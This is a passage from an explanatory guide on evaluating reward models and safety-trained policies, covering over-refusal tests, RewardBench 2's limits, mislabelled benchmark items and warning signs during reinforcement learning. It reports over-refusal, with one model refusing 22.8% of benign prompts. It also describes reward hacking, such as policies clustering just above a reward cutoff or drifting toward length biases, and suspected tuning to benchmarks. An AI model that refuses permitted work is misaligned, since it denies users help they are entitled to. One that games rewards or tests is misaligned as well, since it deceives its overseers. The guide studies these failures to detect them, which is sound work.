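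OpenAI also asked human reviewers which of two responses better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. This is a useful overall check because reviewers compare whole responses. But each reviewer decides how much weight to give safety, so the result can't replace separate measurements of safety and helpfulness.

### Testing for over-refusal

A policy can get an excellent safety score by refusing too much. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of responses to risky requests, scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00, as would a policy that refused every request. If the lock question were in the test, the bare refusal would score 1 and the general overview probably 0.5, though many developers would prefer the overview.

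*RSI Arena* (2026), which evaluates models that AI agents trained, shows why a second test is necessary. The model with the lowest measured risk on one safety test refused 22.8% of benign prompts, compared with 2.4% for a reference model. Its low risk may therefore have come partly from excessive caution.

Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, cites two such tests, XSTest and OR-Bench. OpenAI's set of prompts on biological risk also included harmless lookalikes. A developer should add prompts from the policy's users, such as the novelist's request for a burglary scene, and count evasive answers as well as explicit refusals.

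The test has to be fairly large. If the refusal rate on harmless prompts rises from 2% to 4%, a developer who tests each policy on a separate sample needs about 1,100 prompts per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each subject needs its own samples, because a policy can become unhelpful about medicine while its overall refusal rate hardly changes.

### What reward-model benchmarks can add

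Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models before using one. The main general benchmark for text is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% on these prompts.

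The best model in the original RewardBench 2 paper scored 84.1% overall. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which lists results from 188 models, the benchmark is not saturated. The safety part has much less room for improvement, since its top score in the original paper was already 96.9%. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests responses that mix text and images, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests long ones, but neither of these newer benchmarks replaces RewardBench 2 for ordinary text.

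A high safety score on RewardBench 2 is also weak evidence against over-refusal. Each safety item has three responses that comply with the request and one that doesn't, so the single correct response must be the one that doesn't. A reward model that favoured refusals regardless of the request would probably do very well, as Tanwar and Atanasova's safety-only models did on tests where refusing was correct. The developer should pair this benchmark with harmless prompts where a proper answer should beat a refusal.

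Choosing among several responses is harder than comparing two. On the 2024 benchmark RMB, Zhou and colleagues found that Starling-RM-34B, one of the best reward models for safety, was right on 79.5% of safety pairs but on only 67.4% of items where it had to rank one response above several others. A developer who plans to use best-of-n should therefore test the ensemble on groups of responses.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses better than they predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results on seven other tests, none of which measures safety. When they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, the benchmark helped identify poor ones, but those scoring from about 50% to 68% produced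 similar policies. Reward models built on a different model lineage from the policy often did badly in training despite high benchmark scores.

That last result complicates the advice to build an ensemble from several base models, since some of them may give the policy a less useful training signal. Malik and colleagues tested single reward models, so it is unclear whether combining them would remove the problem. A short training run with each proposed member would show which ones train the policy well.

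The original RewardBench is even less reliable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, to find items where stronger models were less likely to agree with the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to a check that used GPT-5.4 to combine several models' judgements. If strong models share an error, this method could flag a correct label as wrong, so a person should confirm the labels that matter most for safety.

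Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the RewardBench 2 paper, agreed with the apparent mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The best protection against both is a private test set of the developer's own prompts, kept out of all training and tuning.

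### Warning signs during training

The developer should save versions of the policy throughout training and test each on the same held-out prompts. Changes in response length, formatting, refusals and people's ratings often reveal a problem while the reward is still rising.

Two signs in the table below are inferred from how the rules work. When the reward jumps at a cutoff, as with Meta's switch, training can push the policy toward responses that only just pass. The developer can count the scores just above and just below the cutoff before and after training, then compare the counts. A cluster just above the cutoff isn't proof of a problem, so people need to read some of those responses.

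The other inferred sign is disagreement that shrinks while error against human labels stays the same. This could happen if a penalty for disagreement moves the policy toward responses that every member overrates, or if the developer retrains the members on the same flawed labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' results showed that rising disagreement isn't a reliable guide either.

| Failure | How it shows | What to change | Status of the sign |
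|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | Ratings from people or a separate judge fall while the reward rises | Return to an earlier version, strengthen the KL penalty and label recent responses | Documented by Gao and colleagues with a simulated judge |
| Shared bias toward length or format | Answers grow longer or use the same structure much more often | Add comparisons where the shorter or plainer answer is better, then retrain the members | Documented by Eisenstein and colleagues |
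| Exploiting a cutoff | Safety scores gather just above it | Replace the jump with a gradual formula and label responses on both sides | Inferred |
| Over-refusal | Refusals rise on harmless prompts, while safety scores stay high | Add harmless lookalikes to training, reward useful answers to them and reconsider the minimum rule | Documented by Kim and colleagues |
| Shared error hidden by agreement | Disagreement shrinks but error against human labels doesn't | Label unanimous responses and add members with different training data | Inferred |
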